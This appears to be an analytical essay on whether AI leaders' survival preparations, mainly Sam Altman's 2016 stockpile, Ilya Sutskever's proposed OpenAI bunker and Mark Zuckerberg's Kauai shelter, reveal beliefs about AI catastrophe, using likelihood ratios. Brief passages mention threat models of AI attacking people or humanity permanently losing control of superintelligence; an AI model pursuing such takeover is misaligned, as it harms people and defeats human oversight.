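# Survivalist Preparations and Bunkers of Technology Leaders as Evidence of Catastrophe Beliefs

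## How a shelter or a stockpile can be evidence of a belief

Since the mid-2010s, several people who build or finance advanced artificial intelligence have stockpiled supplies, bought remote land or dug underground rooms, and others have talked of doing so. This is usually called prepping, which means storing supplies, learning skills or securing a place to live through a breakdown of normal services. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, published in October 2025, collects some of the best-known cases. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has an underground space on his Hawaiian estate that he calls "just like a little shelter". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, reportedly told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before they released artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most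 intellectual work.

Journalists and critics often treat the private preparations of AI leaders as evidence of a fear of AI that their public optimism hides. The BBC article calls it strange that people working on highly intelligent machines "also seem deeply afraid" of them. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, draws on the BBC's reporting and makes the argument more forcefully. She writes that these leaders promise the public cured diseases and a basic income for all while putting their own money into land, gold and guns. She describes the supplies of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as preparation for an armageddon brought on by AI, but in the 2016 remarks she quotes, he lists the supplies without naming any danger.

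Technology leaders' public statements weaken the claim that they are hiding a fear of catastrophe. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reprints it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that by June 2025 Elon Musk had put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, Amodei had said 10 to 25%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" while remaining an optimist.

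Part of the claim still holds. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him alongside two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Outsiders cannot check the private conversations Coxon describes, but he was in a position to hear them. If he is right, leaders admit their fear in public but understate it, and a shelter could at most indicate how strong the fear is or what exactly they are afraid of.

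### Why conduct might count for more than words

AI leaders have reasons both to play up the danger of AI and to play it down. Critics cited by Axios say that AI companies play it up to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the leading firms, and one AI executive told the BBC that grand talk about AGI is "great marketing". A calm forecast can also help with customers and politicians. Speakers give up little by saying either, but a bunker costs money, and its owner gets full value from it only if things go badly.

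Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes between asking people what they believe and inferring their beliefs from their choices. The standard approach in economics is to infer beliefs from choices, partly because this identifies the beliefs people are ready to act on. A bet is the cleanest case because the bettor is trying only to profit from being right about the world, not to change it.

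But Baccelli's main subject is how this method fails. He imagines an election expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win but thinks the victory would ruin her country so badly that she would not care about any money she won. Her bets would mislead anyone who tried to infer her forecast from them. In another case, a surgeon, Mr Smith, believes that an operation on his wife is equally likely to kill or cure her. Money keeps its ordinary value for him if she lives, but if she dies, a sum is worth only its square root. Suppose he can bet, for a prize of 100, either on her death or on an event that he gives one chance in ten and that can happen only if she lives. The bet on her death is worth ½ × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the other bet. With a prize of 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks her death. An observer would conclude from the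 first choice that he thinks her death unlikely and from the second that he thinks it fairly likely, although his belief is the same in both cases.

A shelter is nearly useless in an ordinary year, but in a collapse it might be worth everything its owner has. The decision to buy one therefore reflects the chance of collapse multiplied by the value of a refuge if collapse comes, and an outside observer cannot separate the two. Similarly, a family that insures its house against fire does not expect a fire. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a forum post that relays an argument by the economics blogger Noah Smith, makes the general point that a bet may not reveal the bettor's beliefs when it offsets a risk the bettor already carries. Most of the preparations at issue look like purchases of this kind.

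### Four beliefs a shelter could express

"Fear of AI" is too vague to test against anyone's conduct. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills very many people or breaks down society but leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of every human being, including anyone in a private shelter. Much of the worry about extinction concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything. A shelter might be evidence of any of four beliefs, which give people reason to behave in quite different ways.

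A bunker is a poor response to the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how people behave under such a threat, shows that a risk of extinction is a reason to consume early. An ordinary risk of dying has a weaker effect on people who care about their descendants, because their savings can pass to their children, whereas extinction would kill the children too. The behavior to look for is therefore spending, or at least not saving. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fits this pattern. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has stopped paying into his retirement account (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

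People can even bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. Caplan (2017) published the terms of one such bet, in which he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not done so by the start of 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn, at $250 against $500. Caplan, an economist who dismisses the idea that the world is about to end, adds that sincere believers would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years and that he has never met one who claims to. That is a fair criticism of people who think extinction is likely. It doesn't apply to the leaders who put the chance at 10 or 20%, since they still expect, on balance, to be alive to repay the loan.

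A second belief is that AI may cause a disaster that many people survive. Much expert worry is about this kind of disaster, even where headlines conflate it with extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities lead to a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They gave the same chance to catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. The study's threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to the worst outcomes. People could turn powerful AI into a weapon, for instance by using it to make a biological one, or they could lose control of the AI itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety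 researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better safeguards. He says that "most people could die", which allows for some survivors. A person who believed this might reasonably want a shelter, whether or not one would work.

Or the owner may fear that AI will provoke a war or an uprising, and prepare to survive a nuclear exchange or a hungry crowd. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay that matches kinds of doom to the conduct each would justify, treats bunkers, weapons and tinned food as a sensible plan for a disaster of this kind, a collapse of the financial system that leaves most of the physical world standing. To an observer, a shelter against a war started by AI looks exactly like a shelter against any other war.

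The last belief is only that something unspecified may go wrong. It need not involve AI. A person can hold it for decades without changing their mind about any technology, and it is enough to explain why someone would have a farm, a generator and a second passport.

The percentages that AI researchers quote do not clearly show which of these beliefs they hold. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate of doom can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who means it that way knows little more than anyone else about which disaster to prepare for.

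### How far ownership should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a person holds the belief, divided by its probability if the person does not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence, however striking, does not help show whether the person holds the belief.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 billionaires fear AI. Before looking at anyone's property, an observer should give each of them a 30% chance of fearing it. Suppose also that 60% of those who fear AI own a hideaway (180 people), as do 50% of the others (350 people). The ratio of these two rates is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. If the observer learns that a certain billionaire owns a hideaway, the chance that this person fears AI becomes 180 ÷ 530, or about 34%, since 180 of the 530 owners fear it. In general, the odds before the discovery (here 30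 to 70) multiplied by the ratio give the odds after it (36 to 70).

So learning about a bunker moves the estimate by only four percentage points. The change is small because of the 50% figure, which is plausible. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, once guessed that about half of the very rich own such a place. Magazine lists of technology leaders with bunkers tend to obscure this. Nobody compiles the matching list of technology leaders without one, or of property and oil magnates with one, and the ratio cannot be worked out from the first list alone.

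On the same invented figures, a billionaire without a hideaway would have about a 26% chance of fearing AI, down from 30%, so the absence of one is weak evidence. Real behaviour may depend on belief even less than these figures assume. *You can't really bet on doom* borrows an anecdote from the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer scientist who announced a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years, then avoided the question of whether he was saving for retirement. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on the man's life. The essay argues that people mostly do what their neighbours do, whatever they believe. There is no accepted way to prepare for doom, preparing makes a person look unserious, and a bet with the wrong date loses even if doom arrives later. The essay also cites research showing that people who know they are dying change their ordinary spending surprisingly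 little.

Some preparations would be much better evidence. Suppose that 60 of the 300 fearful billionaires had made a certain preparation and only 7 of the other 700 had. The ratio would then be 20, and anyone who had made it would have about a 90% chance of fearing AI, even though four in five of the fearful had not made it. To get a ratio like that, the preparation would have to be useful against AI and little else, because anything that also helps in an earthquake, a riot or a pandemic will attract buyers who never think about AI. The owner would also have to have made it after beginning to fear AI, and its cost would have to be large relative to the owner's wealth. A $1 million hideaway takes a thousandth of a $1 billion fortune, the same share as $200 from a household worth $200,000, and at that price a very small chance of any disaster might justify it. Soares's decade without retirement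 savings is better evidence in this respect than most bunkers, since it will leave him badly off if he is wrong, and he himself gives AI as the reason.

### What to ask about each case

How much a particular shelter or stockpile is worth as evidence depends on a few plain facts.

- **What exists?** A finished room or a land deed is conduct. A remark in a meeting about a bunker that nobody built is talk again, and as cheap as other talk.
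- **Who says so?** The owner may have described it on the record, or the account may come from building permits, from workers, or from unnamed colleagues by way of a book.
- **When did it begin?** A purchase that came before its owner took AI seriously needs some other explanation.
- **Which danger was named, and by whom?** Reporters have sometimes supplied the AI threat themselves.
- **What does the owner say?** Zuckerberg answered "no" when an interviewer asked whether he was building a doomsday bunker. A denial like that should move nobody far in either direction, because a man with a secret bunker would give the same answer as a man with a large basement. An owner's unprompted account of what the place is for deserves more weight, above all if it dates from before the press took an interest.

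## Sam Altman's stockpile and land in Big Sur, 2016 to 2025

Most of what journalists cite about Sam Altman's preparations comes from a few remarks he made in 2016, which Tad Friend quoted in a profile for the New Yorker's 10 October issue. The magazine titled it "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, as Lashinsky noted in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* (2016). Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. He had co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit the year before, partly out of fear of AI's power, according to Hagy (2023) in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*. The danger of AI was therefore already on his mind when he described his supplies, and he may have bought them because of it.

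### A hobby, and three ways the world could end

Altman made the remarks while listing his hobbies to a group whom Friend calls "the Shypmates", presumably staff of the delivery start-up Shyp. He said he liked racing cars, of which he owned five, including two McLarens, and flying rented planes around California. He then added an "odd one", prepping for survival. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reprinted the passage the same week.

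Altman explained to his bewildered listeners that his friends, when drunk, "talk about the ways the world will end". Five years earlier, a Dutch laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus to make it far more contagious. Since then, he said, the chance that somebody would release a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years had become "well, nonzero". The other favourite scenarios were "A.I. that attacks us" and "nations fighting with nukes over scarce resources". He said he tried not to think about it too much, but he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli army and "a big patch of land in Big Sur" that he could fly to.

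Friend adds that Altman's backup plan, if the pandemic came, was to fly with his friend Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, to Thiel's house in New Zealand. The wording is Friend's rather than Altman's, but the plan is the only preparation in the passage that either of them ties to a particular danger. Altman never said which of the three scenarios the guns or the land were for.

### What each item is good for

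Potassium iodide has the narrowest use. The thyroid gland absorbs iodine from the blood, including the radioactive iodine that a nuclear explosion or a reactor accident releases. A dose fills the gland with ordinary iodine, which leaves little room for the radioactive kind. The pills work only if people take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it, and they protect no other organ. Barchart, a financial-news site, overstates their effect in an undated article on Altman's supplies, which describes them as a protection against radiation in nuclear incidents.

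Israel gave gas masks to its citizens in case of chemical attack, the threat they protect against best. With a suitable filter, a mask also keeps out an airborne virus, but only while it is worn. It would help on a trip outdoors, but no one could bear to wear it constantly through months of a pandemic. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, so in an outbreak of the altered bird flu that Altman described, they would treat only the bacterial pneumonia that sometimes follows influenza. They would be more useful in a disaster that closed pharmacies and left people with infected wounds.

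A person who stores guns to deter looters, or gold to buy goods after the banks fail, is picturing a catastrophe that other people survive. Water and batteries are useful in any breakdown of services. In California, an earthquake is a likely cause of such a breakdown, though Altman didn't mention earthquakes.

Big Sur is a thinly populated stretch of coast south of San Francisco. Its distance from crowds would help during a pandemic or riot, or after a nuclear attack on cities. Altman could fly there if the roads were blocked, but he rented the planes he flew, and one might be hard to get in an emergency.

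None of these things protects against AI in particular. The masks and iodide would help if an AI attacked people with a virus or started a nuclear war, but no more than if humans had done so. Surprisingly, Altman mentioned neither food nor a room with filtered air, though someone mainly afraid of an engineered virus might want such a room first. The omissions may mean little, since he was speaking off the cuff.

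### "I do it for fun"

Altman expanded on his remarks in an email to Business Insider that month, writing that most of his friends "don't think the world is actually going to end". They think technology makes the world more volatile, which leaves "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". For people who think this way, supplies are a kind of insurance against a tail risk, an unlikely event with very large consequences.

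In the rest of the reply, Altman played down his own preparations. He confirmed that he had "that stuff", but wrote that Big Sur was his favourite place in the world anyway and that survival gear "just appeals to little boy survival fantasies so I do it for fun". He added, "I don't expect to ever use it."

Altman's account deserves some skepticism, because he wrote it after the profile had drawn attention to his supplies, and the head of an investment firm has reason not to look like a crank. But the profile supports him. He had mentioned prepping alongside racing cars and flying, to people who were baffled by it. The cost is also consistent with a hobby. Guns, pills, masks and batteries probably cost him less than either of his McLarens, and he says he would have wanted the land regardless. He could have spent that much without thinking any disaster was likely.

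### "Structures", then basements

A pandemic came in 2020, though it was far milder than the one Altman had described. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners that March, which would have made the flight with Thiel hard to carry out when he might have wanted it. During the pandemic, Altman bought a ranch in Napa, north of San Francisco, for $15.7 million. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to crap’*, reports that the ranch grows wine grapes and raises cattle, and that he spends weekends there with his family, hiking without a phone signal. The ranch's remoteness and food production could suggest a refuge, but they also fit a rich man's weekend house, which is how Altman uses it.

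In October 2023, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Altman whether AI worried him so much that he had prepared a bunker. They were at WSJ Tech Live, the newspaper's conference in Laguna Beach, California. Jones's *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (2023) includes a photograph of him at the event. According to Business Insider, he replied, "I would say no," and added, "I have like structures, but I wouldn't say a bunker." He then called the question ridiculous, because "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." He did not explain what the structures were, and his representatives did not answer Business Insider's request for comment.

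The chief executive of an AI company would obviously rather not admit to a bunker built against AI. But a man bent on reassuring the audience would have told them that AI was going to be fine. Altman instead gave them a reason for having no AI bunker that makes AGI sound worse than anything a bunker is for. If he believed it, he had no reason to build for that outcome. (Whether he was right that no shelter would help is a separate matter.)

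Altman gave more detail in July 2025 on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast recorded at OpenAI's San Francisco office. He said he had "underground concrete, heavy reinforcement basements" but nothing he would call a bunker. Von told him that this was a bunker. Altman asked what the difference was, and Von suggested that a bunker is a place to hide "when it all goes off". Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*, which reprints an Economic Times report of the exchange, says the basement is under Altman's home. In the remarks it quotes, Altman does not say where the basements are or whether they are the "structures" of 2023.

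Altman then volunteered that he had been thinking he should "really do a good version of one of those". He said this was not "because of AI" but because "people are dropping bombs in the world again". Israel and the United States had bombed Iran the month before, so his explanation at least fits the timing. By 2025 he was considering a proper shelter, whereas in 2016 he had not expected to use any of his supplies.

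This answer calls for caution. In the interview, Altman worried about mental health, privacy and who should govern powerful AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, points out that neither man discussed the possibility that AI might push humans into a supporting role. If Altman was avoiding the subject of AI catastrophe throughout the hour-and-a-half interview, he might well have named a different danger when bunkers came up. Even so, he volunteered details about the shelter's concrete to Von, a comedian with a large audience, so he was probably not trying to hide it.

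Altman also said in the interview that he no longer had much time for hobbies, which in 2016 had included prepping, because he had a baby at home and was busy at work.

### 2026: more talk of AI, none of shelters

The July 2025 answer appears to be the last Altman has given about a shelter. In 2026 he spoke often about the danger of AI. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he said in September in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), adding that things had "all gone quite well so far". Days later he discussed with the editor of Fortune what he would do if he realised that AI could not be built safely. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports his view that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Since he thinks that no basement would help, stopping development is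 a more sensible response for him than building a shelter.

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house at night and threatened to burn down an OpenAI office, Munis reports. The attack cannot explain why Altman had basements he had already described nine months earlier, but it gives him a good reason to want reinforced rooms even if society never breaks down.

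### Whether any of it was for AI

The main evidence that Altman's preparations reflected a fear of AI is his 2016 remarks. He named AI as one of three dangers, less than a year after he helped found a laboratory partly because he feared it. There is no equipment to buy that protects specifically against "A.I. that attacks us", so a person who feared it might well have settled for guns, water and remote land. His denials came later, when he ran a company that sold AI.

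But Altman's 2016 account already suggested that he was more worried about a pandemic than about AI. He named a virus first, and it was the only danger for which he gave a cause and a time span. His only escape plan tied to a particular danger was for a pandemic. He also had little reason then to divert attention from AI. OpenAI was not yet selling ChatGPT, and its stated purpose was to keep AI from doing harm, so he might have been expected to play up the danger. His early remarks are therefore better evidence than his later denials or other people's later descriptions of his motives.

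Altman's denials also don't rule out an indirect influence from AI. In 2023 he spoke of AGI going wrong, which seems to mean extinction or something close to it. In the reported exchanges from 2023 and 2025, nobody pressed him on smaller disasters in which his supplies would be of some use, such as a virus that a terrorist designs with the help of AI, or a war that AI provokes. AI might therefore have raised his estimate of the risk of a pandemic or a war, and so contributed to a purchase that he would truthfully describe as being about pandemics or war. His 2016 email is consistent with this, since it blames technology in general for a more volatile world, but the evidence seems to support no more than the possibility.

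There is also a simpler link between the supplies and the laboratory. A person who enjoys thinking about unlikely disasters may be drawn both to stockpiling potassium iodide and to a project for making AI safe, so the two would tend to go together even if nobody stockpiled because of AI. Altman publicly expressed his worry about AI by signing the extinction statement of May 2023, so his owning gas masks adds almost no further evidence of it.

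### How the list became an AI stockpile

The interpretation that Altman was preparing for an AI catastrophe appeared soon after the profile was published. SFist opened its October 2016 article by saying that Altman saw "an apocalypse caused by artificial intelligence" on the horizon, then quoted the passage in which he mentioned bird flu first.

The list came back into circulation when ChatGPT made Altman famous. Futurism revisited the profile in early 2023 and compared him to a prepper in the television series *The Last of Us*. The headline of The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* continues "In Case AI Takes Over", although the article quotes his sentence about the virus in full. Analytics India Magazine called the patch of land a "purported bunker in Big Sur" and said nuclear fusion might keep it running for years after a super-powerful AI had taken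 over. Hagy merged two of the three dangers by having AI uprisings set nations fighting over scarce resources, whereas Altman had described nuclear war between nations as a danger separate from AI.

Later writers also described the stockpile in the present tense. In October 2025 Harrison Dupré wrote that Altman "is known to have" it, based on the 2016 quotation. A year later Altman told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026) ("Building AI while digging bunkers: what are Silicon Valley's elite afraid of?"), contrasts his call to tolerate hacking, fraud and misuse with the guns and gold of ten years before. It accuses him of keeping a way out for himself while asking the public to carry the risk.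 The complaint about fairness has some force, because he can afford protection that most people cannot. But it is little evidence of what he expects from AI, and the same article concedes that Silicon Valley's earlier land purchases may have been only about pandemics or unrest.

In November 2026 the Russian news outlet RBC summarised a Der Spiegel article on how the "princes of AI" are preparing for the end of the world. According to RBC's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), Altman "is stocking up" on weapons, gold and medicines. He may be, but his last known inventory dates from 2016.

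## Ilya Sutskever's proposed bunker for OpenAI's scientists, 2023

Altman named AI as one danger among three and never said which of his supplies were for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, was more direct. In the summer of 2023 he told a group of new researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The journalist Karen Hao published the remark in May 2025, in her book *Empire of AI* and in an excerpt in the Atlantic. Unlike Altman, who had guns and land, Sutskever seems only to have talked about a bunker.

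### One witness, and two people who had heard it before

Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the passage from the Atlantic. While laying out a plan for the newcomers, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted and asked what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and added that going inside would of course be "optional".

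Hao's source for the exchange is the unnamed researcher who interrupted. Two other people told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. She doesn't say they were at the meeting, so their accounts support the claim that he often talked about a bunker, but not the exact wording. The quote appeared in print almost two years later, and the passage mentions no recording or notes, so the wording depends on one person's memory. A new employee would probably remember hearing about a bunker, though.

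Hao gives the reason for the bunker in her own words, between Sutskever's two quoted sentences. She writes that governments everywhere would badly want so powerful a technology, and that the core scientists would need protection. She is most likely condensing what he said in the room, but she could also be drawing on people who heard him on other occasions, or supplying the reasoning herself.

Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI appears to have clarified this. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, say they asked both for comment outside normal hours and received no reply. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* reports that Sutskever declined to comment.

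Sutskever testified twice in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, first in a deposition on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which contains only part of the full record, includes no question about a bunker. The lawyers mostly asked about the attempt to remove Altman and Sutskever's financial stake in OpenAI. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

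The trial was unlikely to provide an explanation. ABC News quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warning the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She also barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, according to The Information.

In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that part of his case against Altman had rested on what a colleague told him. He said he had since learned that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation". The bunker story is also secondhand, so it too calls for further investigation.

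No published account of the remark mentions a site, budget, design or building work. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The company would presumably have paid for the bunker, so even a finished one would not have shown that he was willing to spend his own money preparing for what he feared.

### A shelter from governments

Taken at face value, Hao's explanation implies that the bunker would protect the scientists from other people. AGI would give whoever controlled it a great advantage, so governments might try to seize it. They might also kidnap the few scientists who understood it for their knowledge, or kill them to keep a rival from using them. A guarded underground site would make kidnapping or killing them harder. The fear has some basis, since assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, in or near their cars.

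Other things Sutskever said fit this reading. Bishop (2025), in *AI will kill us/save us*, a review of Hao's book, recounts that Sutskever worried aloud to colleagues that bad actors coming after OpenAI's technology might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to get at the company's secrets. He also told three board members in 2023 that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". In his 2025 deposition, he compared deciding who will be in charge of AGI to "choosing between different politicians", and said he thought the winner would most likely be someone skilled in the use of power. Sutskever seems to have thought of AGI partly as a prize that the wrong people might get hold of.

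The bunker plan has obvious flaws. A government that wanted AGI could seize the computers that run it, which fill whole data centres and would be very hard to move underground with the scientists. The American government would not need to attack, since it could send officials with a court order. These flaws suggest that Sutskever had not worked out the details. They are weaker evidence that he wasn't serious, because clever people often sincerely propose bad plans.

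In *AI #117* (2025), an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that planning a bunker was better than not seeing the need for a plan, even if Sutskever had not realised that a bunker would be useless against the AGI itself. He added that it might help against some other threats, especially in a brief early period. A reader objected that Sutskever clearly knew a bunker would not protect against the AGI, and wanted it only for the turmoil of the transition to AGI.

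The reader has the stronger argument, because nothing Hao attributes to Sutskever suggests he thought a bunker could keep out a hostile AGI. But the reader relies on Hao's sentence about governments, which is her paraphrase, so we can't tell from it exactly how clearly Sutskever saw the point.

### A joke with a serious point

Sutskever may not have meant a real building. He mentioned "the bunker" as if everyone already knew about it, and his assurance that nobody would have to go in sounds like a deadpan joke. If so, he was telling a room of new employees that their work was important enough that people might one day come after them for it.

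Sutskever liked dramatic gestures and may well have talked about a bunker for effect. Hao and a colleague reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that, at a gathering of OpenAI's leaders, he set fire to a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share its makers' aims. Two sources say he mentioned the bunker often, but that does not settle whether he was serious, since people repeat jokes as readily as intentions. The lack of any site or budget is consistent with a joke, but equally consistent with an early idea whose author left the company within a year.

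The researcher who interrupted does not seem to have found the remark funny, and later described Sutskever to Hao as a believer in a coming "rapture". But a newcomer could have missed a joke by the chief scientist, and it is hard to judge whether he was joking without having heard his tone of voice. A half-serious remark about a fear he really had would explain all the testimony, and it would still be evidence of the fear.

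### The "rapture", and how it got into the headlines

The claim that Sutskever wanted protection from AGI itself rests largely on the word "rapture", which was the researcher's word, not Sutskever's. The researcher told Hao that a group of people, including Sutskever, believed that "building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added that this was meant literally.

Christians who believe in the rapture expect the faithful to rise to meet Christ, and many of them also expect years of disaster for everyone left behind. The word suggests both rescue and ruin, which suits Hao's description of Sutskever. People around him, she writes, saw him as "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever. In an interview that year, summarised by the Marketing AI Institute, he called the coming change "monumental, earth-shattering".

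Several outlets presented the rapture as the danger the bunker would protect against. NDTV described a shelter for OpenAI's top researchers in case the release of AGI triggered an end-of-the-world "rapture", and VICE made a similar claim in its headline. VICE also reported that the researcher asked whether Sutskever was serious, but in Hao's account the researcher only asked, "the bunker?" Windows Central's subheading described Sutskever as shielding key scientists from threats posed by AGI, and the article never mentions governments.

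Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, also leaves out the reason about governments and writes that an apocalypse seemed a foregone conclusion to Sutskever. She makes the sourcing sound stronger than it is by saying that two other people present for the exchange confirmed that he mentioned a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova make a similar mistake when they attribute his remark about optional entry to "people present at the time". Their headline, about a doomsday bunker for the day when machines become smarter than man, could easily mislead someone who read only the headline, but their article does give the reason about governments.

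Months later, in October 2025, Harrison Dupré still quoted the remark without Sutskever's reason for the bunker, which was to protect the core scientists. The quotation came just after a statement that people in the AI industry fear uncontrollable AGI will bring down the current order. A year later, Huxiu included the reason and noted that the bunker was only a proposal, but still took the remark as evidence that Sutskever was afraid of his own technology. He probably was, but other evidence supports this better than the bunker does.

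### What the remark shows about his beliefs

Sutskever did take the risk of extinction seriously. He signed the same public statement as Altman in May 2023. He responded to the danger from AI itself with research, and by that summer he was spending half his time on AI safety, according to Hao. This work included what OpenAI called "superalignment", an effort to keep people in control of superintelligence.

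A bunker would make little sense as a second safeguard against AGI itself. Altman said that autumn that no shelter would help if AGI goes wrong, and Sutskever had no obvious reason to think otherwise. Sutskever also spoke of building the bunker before OpenAI released AGI, so he assumed that the release would go ahead. Someone who expected AGI to kill everyone probably wouldn't plan to release it, or make entering the only shelter optional. The reason Hao gives for the bunker also assumes that governments would still exist and scientists would still be worth protecting.

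Among the AI leaders whose preparations journalists cite, Sutskever made the closest link between a shelter and AI. He tied the bunker's timing to the release of AGI and meant it for the people who would build AGI. Fear of an earthquake or a pandemic would not explain either choice. Even as a joke, the remark would be strange from someone who thought AGI was a century away or sure to arrive peacefully. The likelihood ratio is therefore high for the belief that AGI was coming and would put its makers in danger from other people. For the belief that AGI would cause extinction, it is probably close to 1, or even below 1.

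Sutskever also risked nothing by making the remark, whereas his campaign against Altman endangered his position at OpenAI. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors before voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, which could be grounds for firing the head of any company. But Hao's sources say Sutskever also believed that Altman's behaviour was destroying the chance of sound decisions about AI safety. If they are right, his conduct that year is better evidence than the bunker remark of how much he worried about AGI and about who would control it.

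Sutskever has since kept working towards superintelligence. In 2024 he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell no products before reaching that goal. By "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The company was still gaining computing power in July 2026, when it got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Someone who thought there was a serious risk of superintelligence killing everyone might do this in the hope of building a safe version before somebody else built a dangerous one, but someone certain of that outcome probably would not.

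## Mark Zuckerberg's underground shelter on Kauai

Mark Zuckerberg has had detailed plans drawn up for an underground shelter, though he has never publicly connected a shelter with AI. In December 2023 Wired published an investigation of Koʻolau Ranch, the estate of about 1,400 acres that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, were developing on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Its reporter, Guthrie Scrimgeour, lived ten minutes away. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Investigative reporter delves into Mark Zuckerberg's land holdings on Kauaʻi* (2025), he explains that he requested the public records because hundreds of people seemed to work on the property and none of them could talk about it.

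### What the plans contain

Morris (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s reported $100 million compound in Hawaii*, summarises Wired's findings. Two mansions with a combined floor area of 57,000 square feet have lifts, offices, conference rooms and an industrial kitchen. A tunnel joins them and branches off to a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter, about the size of a basketball court, with a living space, a mechanical room and an escape hatch. The shelter's door is to be metal filled with concrete, a type that TIME, following Wired, calls common in bunkers and bomb shelters. The plans also include eleven treehouses linked by rope bridges.

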